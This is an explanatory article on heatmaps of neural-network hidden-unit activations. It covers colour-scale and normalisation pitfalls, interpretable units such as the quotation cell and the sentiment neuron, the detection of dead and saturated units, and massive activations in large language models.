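# Heatmaps of hidden-unit activations: where they help and why they scale poorly

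## What is a heatmap of hidden-unit activations?

A heatmap of hidden-unit activations shows the numbers inside a neural network as it processes an input, with each number drawn as a patch of colour. Researchers use these heatmaps mostly for networks that process a sequence, such as the characters of a text, because the colours show how the numbers change from step to step.

The practice predates deep learning. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces it to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 plotted the hidden units of small networks trained on an artificial language and saw that the units followed grammatical relations such as agreement. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a recent example, a website that colours text by the activations of single units in OLMo-7B, an open language model.

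### Units, activations and states

The easiest network to start with is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which takes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as

h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + V x_t)

Here x_t is the list of numbers that represents the current character or word, and h_(t−1) is the list computed at the previous step. W and V are tables of weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The function f acts on each entry separately. Ming and colleagues use tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

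The whole vector h_t is the hidden state at step t. Each of its D numbered positions is a hidden unit, which many papers call a neuron, and the number that a unit holds at a given step for a given input is its activation. For one unit, the equation amounts to a weighted sum of all D previous activations and all entries of the current input, passed through tanh. The network computes its output from h_t, so anything it has retained about the earlier text has to sit somewhere in those D numbers. That is why people want to look at them. (The vocabulary varies: Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, use "hidden state" for a single dimension of the vector, which is a hidden unit in the terms above.)

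A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with a second vector, the cell state c_t. At each step, the network scales the old cell state and adds a new amount, so a value can stay almost unchanged for many steps. The hidden state is h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the gate o_t holds a number between 0 and 1 for each unit. A heatmap can show either vector. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) uses colour to show tanh(c_t), and Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with than hidden states.

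A transformer, the design behind current large language models, passes tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of a token's initial vector and everything that the layers so far have added to it. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units are called MLP neurons. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

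### One table, two pictures

Suppose a tiny RNN with four hidden units processes six characters of computer code, x="hi". These activations are invented:

| Unit | x | = | " | h | i | " |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

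A state heatmap keeps this grid but replaces each number with a coloured square, from deep blue at −1 through white at 0 to deep red at 1. Row 1 becomes two blue squares, three red ones and a blue one, changing colour at the opening quotation mark and again at the closing one. Row 2 is an even band of pink. Row 3 is red under the letters and blue under the punctuation, and row 4 fades from red to white and then to very pale blue. A reader can also see all four units at once and compare them at any character.

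Token colouring displays one row of the heatmap on the text itself. For unit 1, the other three rows are dropped and each character is printed on its colour: `x=` on blue, `"hi` on red, and the last quotation mark on blue. Without the grid, the text can run on for pages. Karpathy and colleagues displayed LSTM cells this way, including ones that track quotations and line length.

The state heatmap uses a whole column for each character, so it only has room for a short text. Six characters are too few to tell whether unit 1 tracks quotation marks or merely happens to be high from the third position to the fifth. A few pages of text with many quotations, coloured by unit 1's activation, would show which. But those pages would show nothing about units 2, 3 and 4, one of which might carry the same information. A reader would need 512 coloured copies of the text to inspect a layer of 512 units,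 the largest size in Karpathy and colleagues' experiments.

Some observations require seeing all the units together. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained networks with 60 units per layer to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and drew the LSTM's state as a column of 60 squares for each word. They placed the grids for two sentences together, with a strip showing the absolute differences. Many units stayed close to zero throughout, and sentences of opposite sentiment differed in only a few units. Colouring the text by one unit at a time would have made this very hard to notice.

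### Choices that change the picture

The same table can produce quite different pictures, depending on three decisions that captions often leave out.

One choice is the type of colour scale. A diverging scale has a neutral colour in the middle and a different hue on each side, while a one-directional (or "sequential") scale runs from light to dark. *The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) recommends a diverging scale for data centred on a value such as zero, and tanh activations fit that description well. On a one-directional scale that starts at zero, the last two squares of row 4, 0.0 and −0.2, would both be white. A one-directional scale is the natural choice for units that can never go negative, such as those with the common activation function ReLU. A blue-white-red scale is misleading for these units if the software puts white at the middle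 of the data, because small positive numbers then turn blue and look negative.

Even a diverging scale can give different kinds of activation the same hue. Many recent transformers use gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two numbers. The product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative, so the scale doesn't distinguish these cases. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose strongest both-negative activations occur where "again" is a plausible next word. Only about 17% of its activations are both-negative, and they found no obvious pattern in the both-positive ones. Their tool therefore keeps separate examples for each of the four sign combinations.

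There is also no convention for which color means what. Karpathy and colleagues' figure uses red for −1 and blue for +1, while the example Belinkov and Glass show uses red for positive values and blue for negative ones. A reader who moves between the two without a legend will mistake positive activations for negative ones and vice versa.

The second decision is the range, which determines the activations that get the extreme colours. Karpathy and colleagues could fix it at −1 and 1 because tanh outputs always lie between those values. Where activations have no such bound, software often takes the range from the data. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) set the ends at plus and minus the largest absolute value, and point out that the same colour can then stand for different values in another layer or experiment.

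Outliers can also distort a colour range taken from the data. If the invented table had a fifth unit with a single activation of 9 (impossible for tanh, but possible for some other activation functions), the range would stretch to ±9 and the 0.9 of unit 1 would drop to a tenth of full colour. Key (2012), in *A tutorial in displaying mass spectrometry-based proteomic data using heat maps*, gives an example with 1,000 ordinary values, 20 outliers and 15 equally spaced colours. Five colours go unused, four go to the outliers, and the 1,000 ordinary values share six. Her remedy is to put the extreme percentiles into one or two end colours and space the rest evenly.

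The decision most likely to mislead is normalisation, that is, rescaling the numbers before colouring them. One can rescale the whole table by a single factor, or rescale each unit separately by subtracting its own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. Per-unit rescaling turns the invented table into this:

| Unit | x | = | " | h | i | " |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
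| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −0.7 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.5 |

After each unit is rescaled separately, the deepest red and the deepest blue in the picture belong to unit 2, which never moved more than 0.02 from 0.5. These colors fall on the two quotation marks, so unit 2 appears to mark where quotations open and close, even though its row is a flat pink band when the whole table shares one scale. The rescaling also moves the zero point, so unit 4 is positive at the letter h in the original table but negative in this one.

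Biologists have encountered the same artefact when plotting gene expression. The methods section of *Zebrafish pigment cells develop directly from persistent highly multipotent progenitors* describes a plotting tool that scales colour separately for each gene, so even weakly expressed genes appear red where their expression is highest. The researchers wrote their own version with one scale for the whole panel.

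Per-unit scaling brings out units that rise and fall together at different strengths, and Key recommends it for that reason unless the numbers themselves have an explicit meaning. Activations do, because they enter the next weighted sum, so one scale for the whole table is the safer default. But using one scale doesn't prove that unit 2 is idle. A swing of 0.02 can still matter if a large weight multiplies it afterwards, and activation heatmaps don't show the weights.

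### Saliency maps and attention maps

Two other displays look almost the same but show different quantities. One is the saliency map, which colours each part of the input by how strongly it affected the output. For each number in a word's input vector, Li and colleagues take the absolute value of the derivative of the correct class's score with respect to that number. Their saliency grids have a row for each word and a column for each dimension, so at a glance they look like state heatmaps turned on their side. But a unit can be active without affecting the output. If the output weights for unit 2 were all zero and the text ended at the last quotation mark, the unit's activation there would still be 0.48, but it would have no effect on the output.

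Saliency is also an imperfect measure of influence. Li and colleagues gave a simple RNN the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The colour on the saliency map was mostly on the second clause, but the network classed the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive. So the first clause determined the classification despite having hardly any colour. They suggest that a first derivative is too rough an approximation for a strongly nonlinear network.

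An attention map has tokens on both axes and shows no hidden units. Attention is the operation that a transformer, or an earlier translation network, uses to combine information from different positions in a text. Each square shows the weight that one position gets in the calculation for another. Belinkov and Glass reproduce a well-known example with an English sentence along one axis and its French translation along the other, where bright squares mark pairs of corresponding words. Elhage and colleagues explain that, in a transformer, these weights determine which tokens information moves between. A separate set of weights, which the map doesn't show, determines what information moves.

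An activation heatmap is the most direct of these displays because it shows the network's activation values with little or no further calculation. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that it is a common way to show a complete hidden state, but they dropped it from their own tool, mainly because it scales badly as the number of units grows. Ming and colleagues likewise argue that plotting the raw values of hundreds or thousands of units does not explain what each unit does.

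## What has colouring the input by one unit's activation shown?

Token colouring has revealed units whose activation tracks something a reader can name, such as whether the current character is inside quotation marks. The best-known examples come from Karpathy and colleagues, who wanted to check whether ordinary training on real text would produce such units. To their knowledge, nobody had shown this, although it is easy to choose weights by hand that make an LSTM cell track quotations (a cell is one position in the cell state, so each hidden unit has one).

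Their networks read one character at a time and output a probability for every possible next character. They trained some on *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, and others on 6.2 million characters of Linux kernel source code, which is full of brackets and indentation. The single-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 cells, and the deeper ones had about the same number of weights. They used the best LSTM for each text to make the coloured passages.

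One cell tracks line length, with a value that starts high after a line break and falls a little with every character until the next break. Other cells switch on inside quotations, the parentheses after an `if`, or strings and comments, and one becomes more active as code is indented further. These cells help predict the next character, because a closing quotation mark is only likely if a quotation is open, and a line break becomes more likely as the line gets longer.

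### Why 230 characters is a long time

The quotation cell is the most interesting of these because it can hold its value for so long. In one passage it stays on for about 230 characters, even though training never directly connected characters that far apart.

Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if each weight changed slightly. Karpathy and colleagues computed the gradient by working backwards from each error, but only through the previous 100 characters. So if the network failed to predict a closing quotation mark 230 characters after the opening one, the gradient from that error did not reflect what the cell had done at the opening mark.

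Their hypothesis is that the cell first develops on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalises to longer ones. The LSTM's update rule makes this plausible. For each cell it is

c_t = f · c_(t−1) + i · g

where g is the proposed new content, and the forget gate f and input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1. To hold a value, a cell needs f close to 1 and i close to 0 at every character that isn't a quotation mark. That rule is the same at the 20th character as at the 200th.

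But f has to be very close to 1. With f at 0.99 and no new input, 37% of the original value is left after 100 characters and only 10% after 230. With f at 0.999, 79% is left after 230. Karpathy and colleagues did find cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9, but that threshold is too low to show that the cells could hold a value this long. A cell could also maintain its value by adding a little through the input gate at each step.

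There is some separate evidence that these networks use distant context. Karpathy and colleagues compared them with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. The best recurrent network had a lower prediction error on both texts (0.84 against 0.889 on the kernel code and 1.077 against 1.195 on the novel). The LSTM did better especially on special characters that depend on text further back. But Karpathy and colleagues compared whole networks and didn't switch off the quotation cell to see whether closing marks became harder to predict. The colours therefore show that the cell's value follows quotations, but not how much the network relies on it.

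The coloured passages are also selected examples of interpretable cells, and the paper gives neither a count of such cells nor a rule for choosing the examples. Among hundreds of cells, a few will match some pattern in a short passage by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a cell that switches at the right character and holds for 230 more, but it could explain weaker matches. Karpathy informally estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interpretable, which would be roughly 26 in a layer of 512. He also warned that such readings are a bit loose, because most of the information in a hidden state is spread over many units.

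### Chords are easier to read than sentences

Strobelt and colleagues looked for readable single units in several kinds of data, with very different results. Such units were rare in text and DNA. The exceptions they list are units for quotation marks, brackets and commas, similar to those Karpathy and colleagues list.

Their results on music were different. They trained an LSTM to predict the next chord in a collection of rock and pop songs containing 219,000 chords. Some units switched on at the start of a common chord progression, stayed on through variants of different lengths, and switched off when the progression resolved. One of them followed I–V–vi–IV, a progression used in many pop songs (the numerals give each chord's position in the key). These are again chosen examples, with no count of how many units behave this way, but the contrast with text comes from people who used the same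 tool on both.

They attribute the difference to the more regular long-term structure of the chord data. A plausible explanation is that much of a pop song can be predicted from a few facts, such as which progression is under way and how much of it is left. One number can store a fact like that. The next word of a newspaper article depends on grammar, topic, who has been mentioned and much else, so there is far less reason to expect each fact to have its own unit. Quotation marks and brackets fit this explanation because they follow stricter rules than the rest of a text.

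The LSTM's gates may also encourage features to line up with single units, as Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) conjecture in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. A gate scales everything its cell holds by the same factor. Suppose a network stored "a quotation is open" as a pattern across ten cells that also stored the topic of the sentence. When the topic changed, the forget gates could not clear the old topic from those cells without also clearing the quotation. Giving the quotation its own cell avoids this problem.

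Even when the training data is very regular, a network may not represent each fact with a single unit. Strobelt and colleagues also trained an LSTM, with two layers of 300 units, on an artificial language of digits and nested parentheses, in which each digit is the current nesting depth. Several units became active together at the fourth level. Colouring the text by any one of these units would make it look like the only unit for depth four.

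### The sentiment neuron

The most famous single unit came from a larger network, a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues trained it on 82 million Amazon reviews, again only to predict the next character. They then used its final cell values on labelled reviews to train a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Even with a training penalty for using many inputs, the classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and one of them followed sentiment closely.

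Token colouring came after this unit had been found, as a way to see what the unit does in the middle of a review, and it worked well for that. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) colours each character from red for negative to green for positive, and the colour shifts sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous". In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and again at the end, although "in the film" carries no sentiment. A single score for the whole review would hide this. The coloured reviews in the paper are a random six from a set of 100 with high contrast, so they are less hand-picked than they might be, but they still make the unit look better than it is.

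Unlike the quotation cell, this unit has a reported accuracy. A single threshold on its final value classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to mean that this one unit holds nearly all the sentiment information in the network.

They also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at +1 and negative at −1, though some of the "negative" ones contained cheerful sentences. This is better evidence than a coloured text can provide, because changing the unit and observing the result shows that the unit influences the output.

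It doesn't show that the unit holds nearly all of the information, and neither does the small gap in accuracy. If many other units carry the same information, adding them to the classifier will barely help, because the classifier already has it. The way to find out is to take the unit away. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the original network's weights, retraining the classifier each time. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on three sets of short reviews (SST, MR and CR) and on the longer IMDB reviews:

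| Inputs to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit never lowers accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and on SST it raises accuracy slightly. Using the unit alone lowers accuracy by about three points on each of the short-review datasets. The single unit comes closest to the full set of units on IMDB, the source of the original comparison. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most beat the sentiment unit.

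I read these results more as correcting the "nearly all" claim than as showing that the unit isn't special. It takes about 100 ordinary units to match it. Donnelly and Roegiest also removed it only from the classifier's inputs, not from the language network. Every unit's update in that network uses the whole previous hidden state, so the other units may have picked up some of their sentiment information from it.

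Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own copy of the network and again found a strongly predictive unit. Its sign was reversed, so the same colour scale would have shown praise in red.

They also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review, and the classifier that used all the final cell values fell from 91.76% to 52.17% accuracy, close to guessing. One added word barely changed accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten brought it down to 50.30%. The coloured reviews already suggest this weakness, because if a unit follows the sentiment of the current passage, its value at the last character mostly reflects the last passage. Radford and colleagues suspected the same when their network did relatively poorly on long reviews.

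Later work on sentiment has moved from single units to combinations of them. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment in a range of large language models. A direction is, in effect, a fixed weighted sum of the units' activations, and a single unit is the special case where only one weight is nonzero. The sum has one value per token, so it can colour a text just as a single unit's activation can.

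### Brain recordings

Outside language, the method needs data with parts that people can name. Sikka, Jamalabadi and colleagues (2020) used such data in *Investigating the temporal dynamics of electroencephalogram (EEG) microstates using recurrent neural networks*. EEG records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The pattern across the scalp stays nearly constant for around 80 milliseconds at a time, and researchers sort these patterns, called microstates, into four classes, A to D. A recording then becomes a long string of the letters A to D.

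Sikka and colleagues trained an LSTM to compress stretches of this string into a hidden state and reconstruct them from it. They then coloured 32 sequences, each 100 time points (400 milliseconds) long, by the activation of one unit. The picture looks like a state heatmap, but each row shows a different sequence and all rows show the same unit. One unit responded to state A. Another responded to transitions between states A and B on one side and C and D on the other.

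They also checked these impressions by computing averages, which was not done in the quotation example. The first unit's mean activation was positive only in state A. However, they checked only the units they had picked out, and they report that many others were too complicated to interpret.

Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, had argued that this way of reading units often requires detailed knowledge of the data, so it may not carry over to time series. The EEG study is only a partial answer to this objection, because its preprocessing had already turned the voltages into four named symbols. Raw voltages would have no letter A for the colour to match. Hasani and colleagues instead isolate each cell, feed it a simple signal such as a sudden step, and measure how quickly its output settles. This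 method needs no labels, but it doesn't show what the cell responds to in the real data.

### Current models and images

Token colouring is still in everyday use. Gerstner and Schütze's 2026 website uses it, and so does Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the internals of language models. Much of Neuronpedia is devoted to features from sparse autoencoders, which it displays the same way as units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active entries from a much longer list.

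Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, extend this colouring to LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes both pictures and text. The model cuts a picture into patches and processes them as tokens, so a neuron has an activation for every patch as well as every word. The researchers shade the words green and make the patches more transparent as the activation rises. Both displays are needed to see that one neuron is highly active on the part of a photograph that shows doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts" in the description.

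The version of LLaVA that Xu and colleagues studied has 352,256 such neurons, too many for people to go through. For each neuron, they select the 50 image–text pairs with the highest activations out of 23,000. This choice can mislead because it leaves out all the pairs with weaker activations. They give some of the selected pairs to GPT-4o, which writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. For pictures, GPT-4o receives the shaded image itself, so a language model now interprets the heatmap. To test a description, they have GPT-4o use it to predict the activations on words, while a separate model, Grounded SAM 2, marks the parts of the picture that match the description. They then measure the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

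This method works particularly well for pictures in convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition. Such a network slides a small table of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes one activation at each position. The resulting grid of activations, called a channel, has the same spatial layout as the picture. Strobelt and colleagues mention these spatial maps as the counterpart of the time series in a recurrent network. If a channel has 14 × 14 activations and the photograph has 224 × 224 pixels, each activation is drawn over a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and all 196 fit on the photograph at once.

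The position of the colour is also more informative here than in a text. In the early layers of a convolutional network, an activation depends only on a small region around its position, so its cause must be in that region. In a recurrent network, the cause can be anywhere earlier in the text, which is how the sentiment unit could change so much after "in the film". Transformers like LLaVA are closer to the recurrent case, because attention moves information between patches.

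A good layout can't help if no unit corresponds to what one is looking for. In OpenAI's study of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, many neurons responded to several different concepts (Fortune, 2021). CLIP could recognise photographs of San Francisco and often the neighbourhood, yet the researchers found no neuron for San Francisco, for California or for cities in general. They believed the information was somewhere in the activations in a less direct form. Colouring a photograph by one neuron at a time would probably miss information in that form.

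## Where do activation heatmaps help in debugging and teaching?

A heatmap can help find faults in a network even when nobody knows what its units represent. The easiest fault to see is a unit that gives the same output for every input.

### Units that have stopped learning

Here are invented activations for a layer of five units that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row is a separate input and each column is a unit, whereas a state heatmap has a row for each unit.

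| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

On a color scale from white at zero to dark red, unit 3 appears as a white stripe from top to bottom, while every other column has some red in it. A heatmap is close to ideal for this task because the stripe is equally visible wherever unit 3 comes in the order, and the reader doesn't need to distinguish the 1.2 in unit 4 from 1.1.

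The stripe matters because of how training works. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights contains the slope of its activation function as a factor. ReLU is flat wherever the weighted sum is negative, so its slope there is zero. If unit 3's sum is negative for every input in the training data, its weights receive no gradient and stay as they are. People call such a unit dead. Unlucky starting weights can cause this, and so can one oversized update during training. (In a deeper layer, changes to earlier layers can still revive the unit by changing its inputs.)

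Units that use tanh have the same problem at both ends of their range. The slope of tanh is 1 − t², where t is the activation. It equals 1 when t is 0, but only 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. A unit whose activation is close to −1 or 1 is called saturated, and it passes back almost none of the gradient that reaches it.

In the recorded lecture *Building makemore Part 3*, Karpathy (2022) uses a grid to check for dead units. His network reads three characters of a name and predicts the next one, using a single hidden layer of 200 tanh units. He runs 32 inputs through the untrained network and plots the activations with one row per input and one column per unit. A square is white if the activation is above 0.99 or below -0.99, and black otherwise. A completely white column would be a dead unit. Many squares are white, but no column is completely white.

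The cause was easy to find from there. The weighted sums ranged from about −15 to 15, and tanh is almost flat over most of that range. Karpathy multiplied the first layer's starting weights by 0.1, which removed all the white, and then settled on 0.2, which left a little. After training, the error on held-out data was 2.10 instead of 2.13, a small improvement. He says that a network this shallow learns fairly well even from a terrible start, but he expects the same mistake to do far more damage in a network with 50 layers, which may not train at all.

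Some of the actual numbers are available in *makemore BatchNorm*, an online notebook that works through the lecture. It prints the activations of the first three and last three units, for the first three and last three inputs:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 198 | Unit 199 | Unit 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8100 | −0.8997 | −0.9993 | −0.9097 | −1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | −1.0000 | −0.9571 | −0.7145 | 0.4898 | 0.9090 | 0.9937 |
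| 3 | 0.9983 | −0.3340 | 1.0000 | 0.9443 | 0.9905 | 1.0000 |
| 30 | −1.0000 | 0.9604 | −0.1418 | −0.1266 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 31 | −1.0000 | −0.4385 | −0.8882 | −0.3316 | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| 32 | −1.0000 | 0.9604 | −0.1418 | −0.1266 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

Unit 200 is above 0.99 in all six rows, so it looks dead in this corner of the grid. But Karpathy saw no white column in the full grid. If the notebook's numbers match his, the unit must drop below 0.99 for at least one of the other 26 inputs.

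Even 32 inputs may be too few to tell whether a ReLU unit is dead. Suppose a healthy unit responds to one input in 20. The chance that it responds to none of 32 random inputs is 0.95³², or about 19%, so in a layer of 200 such units about 39 would look dead. Karpathy's more reliable test is to run the whole training set through the network and list the units that never activate.

Unit 1 has a different problem. Its absolute value exceeds 0.99 in five of the six rows, but it is at −1 in four of them and near 1 in the other. Karpathy's black-and-white grid of absolute values treats the two ends alike, which suits his question because the gradient vanishes at both. But unlike a unit fixed at 1, a unit that jumps between −1 and 1 still gives the next layer some information about the input. Both units would have a white column in his grid, while on a blue-white-red scale only the fixed unit's column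 would be a uniform color.

### When a count is better than a picture

In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues used a count for a similar check on LSTM gates, which can also get stuck near 0 or 1. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They ran the test text through the network, calculated the fraction of time each gate spent in each state, and plotted each gate as a circle, with the right-saturated fraction on the horizontal axis and the left-saturated fraction on the vertical axis.

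A forget gate that is nearly always open appears in the bottom right corner, and one that is nearly always shut appears in the top left. A gate that is partly open most of the time appears near the origin. There were several forget gates in the bottom right but none in the top left, so no cell erased its memory at every step. The output gates had no extreme cases either, so no cell was permanently hidden from the rest of the network or visible to it.

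Surprisingly, the circles in the first layer clustered near the origin, while those in the higher layers were further out. Karpathy and colleagues found this in all their models and struggled to explain it. They found something similar in the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, where the gates suggested that the first layer barely used the previous hidden state.

This would be hard to find with a heatmap. The test text had about 300,000 characters, so a heatmap of a layer of 512 forget gates would need over 150 million squares, while the plot needs 512 circles. A heatmap of a short excerpt would fit on the screen, but the excerpt might not be typical, and it takes a lot of text to support the claim that *no* gate is always shut.

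This plot discards all information about timing. A gate that is open for the first half of the text and shut for the second half has the same circle as one that alternates with every character. The quotation cell would appear as another circle, with nothing to connect it to quotation marks.

A count for a whole layer hides more than a count for each unit. For a deeper network later in his lecture, Karpathy replaces the grid with a histogram of each layer's activations and the percentage beyond 0.97. That percentage is about 20% in the first layer and settles at about 5% in the later ones. He can then quickly see how changing the scale of the starting weights affects every layer. But 5% could mean that one unit in 20 is always saturated, or that every unit is saturated on one input in 20. The first is a fault and the second is probably harmless. A separate fraction for each unit, as in the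 gate plots, distinguishes them.

Even the fraction of inputs that saturate each unit can miss a fault that affects many units on a single input. Suppose one corrupted input out of 32 saturates all 200 units. The heatmap shows this as an obvious white stripe from left to right, but each unit's fraction rises by only about three percentage points, which is easy to miss.

A count is usually better than a heatmap for detecting a fault that one can define in advance. It covers all the data, and software can compute it at every training step without anyone watching. Monitorch's *Activations* page describes a library that does this, recording a death rate (the proportion of units that pass on no information for any input in a batch) and an activation rate (the proportion of outputs that are active over a pass through the dataset). A heatmap is more useful before anyone has decided what to count.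 It is also a quick way to check whether one has interpreted a suspicious percentage correctly.

### A fault found in a line plot

Published cases of someone fixing a real project by looking at activations are less common than demonstrations. Strobelt and colleagues report one from genomics. A researcher contacted them after hearing of their tool and used it mostly to debug a network that combined recurrent and convolutional layers to predict where proteins bind to DNA. The training sequence was 2.3 billion base pairs long. He noticed that one layer was using very few of its units, and that another contained significant artefacts from a poorly aligned convolutional layer.

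Like dead units, both faults are easy to spot because they affect many values at once and a viewer can notice them without knowing what any unit means. But he saw them in LSTMVis, which shows each unit's activation as the height of a line across the sequence. His case is therefore good evidence for looking at raw activations but only weak evidence for showing them as colours.

A heatmap might have worked as well as the line plot. Idle units would appear as blank rows that he could count, whereas in a line plot they overlap near zero. An artefact that recurred at regular positions would probably appear as vertical bands. But nobody compared the two, and the researcher also had features that a static heatmap lacks. He could zoom from single bases to long stretches, rescale the axis for layers with different ranges, and line up the activations with the predicted and actual binding sites. Strobelt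 and colleagues say that his observations informed later experiments, but they give no figures for how much the model improved.

People have used displays that group or rearrange the units first to diagnose other problems, such as class imbalance and annotation errors. They found the class imbalance with RNNVis, a tool by Ming and colleagues, and the annotation errors with topographic maps by Krug and colleagues.

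### Four numbers among 40,000

A few activations in large language models are far larger than the rest, which is easy to miss in a heatmap but visible in a plot of raw activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B, an open model, and plotted the hidden state at a middle layer. Of its about 40,000 numbers, one for each combination of token and dimension, at most four were enormous. The largest was around 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2.

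The four were also always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Other models had their own fixed dimensions, and in some models the large values also appeared at words such as "and" or "of". Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state.

They drew this as a three-dimensional plot, with tokens along one side, dimensions along the other and magnitude as height, so the massive activations appear as spikes above a flat surface. In an ordinary heatmap of the same table, if the colour range ends at ±2,600, the median activation gets less than 0.01% of full colour, and everything except the four squares looks white. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so in an image 1,000 pixels wide each square is about a quarter of a pixel across. Depending on how the software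 shrinks the image, a massive activation could fade or disappear.

Key's remedy for outliers, which gives the extreme percentiles one or two end colours, makes this worse. In LLaMA2-7B, the top 1% of magnitudes starts at 1.1. If those 400 activations share the darkest colour, the reader cannot tell 1.2 from 2,600 or pick out the four massive activations. A logarithmic scale for magnitude would avoid both problems, but it would hide the sign. Printing the five largest values and their positions next to the heatmap would also avoid both problems.

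Massive activations also differ from the outlier features that researchers had already found in language models. An outlier feature is a dimension whose values are large at many tokens, so it would look more like a stripe in a heatmap. Using a threshold of 6, Sun and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained massive activations. A stripe of values around 6 would be invisible on a colour scale that extends to 2,600.

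#### Are they a fault?

LLaMA2-7B relies on these four extreme values, even though they look like a bug. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero and let the rest of the computation continue, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting four ordinary activations to zero did no damage. The extreme values hardly depend on what the text is about, and replacing them with their average over other texts also did no damage, which suggests that the model uses them as constants.

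The same spikes can matter much less in another model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. This table gives some of their results as perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error where lower is better:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
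| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

All five models have activations that meet the definition. Removing them makes Mistral useless but Phi-4 only slightly worse. Owen and colleagues found only a weak sign of which models will be badly damaged. The damage tends to be worse where the values shoot up in the first few layers, stay level and drop sharply at the end, but Gemma-7B is an exception. So, as with the sentiment unit, researchers have to intervene to find out how much the activations matter.

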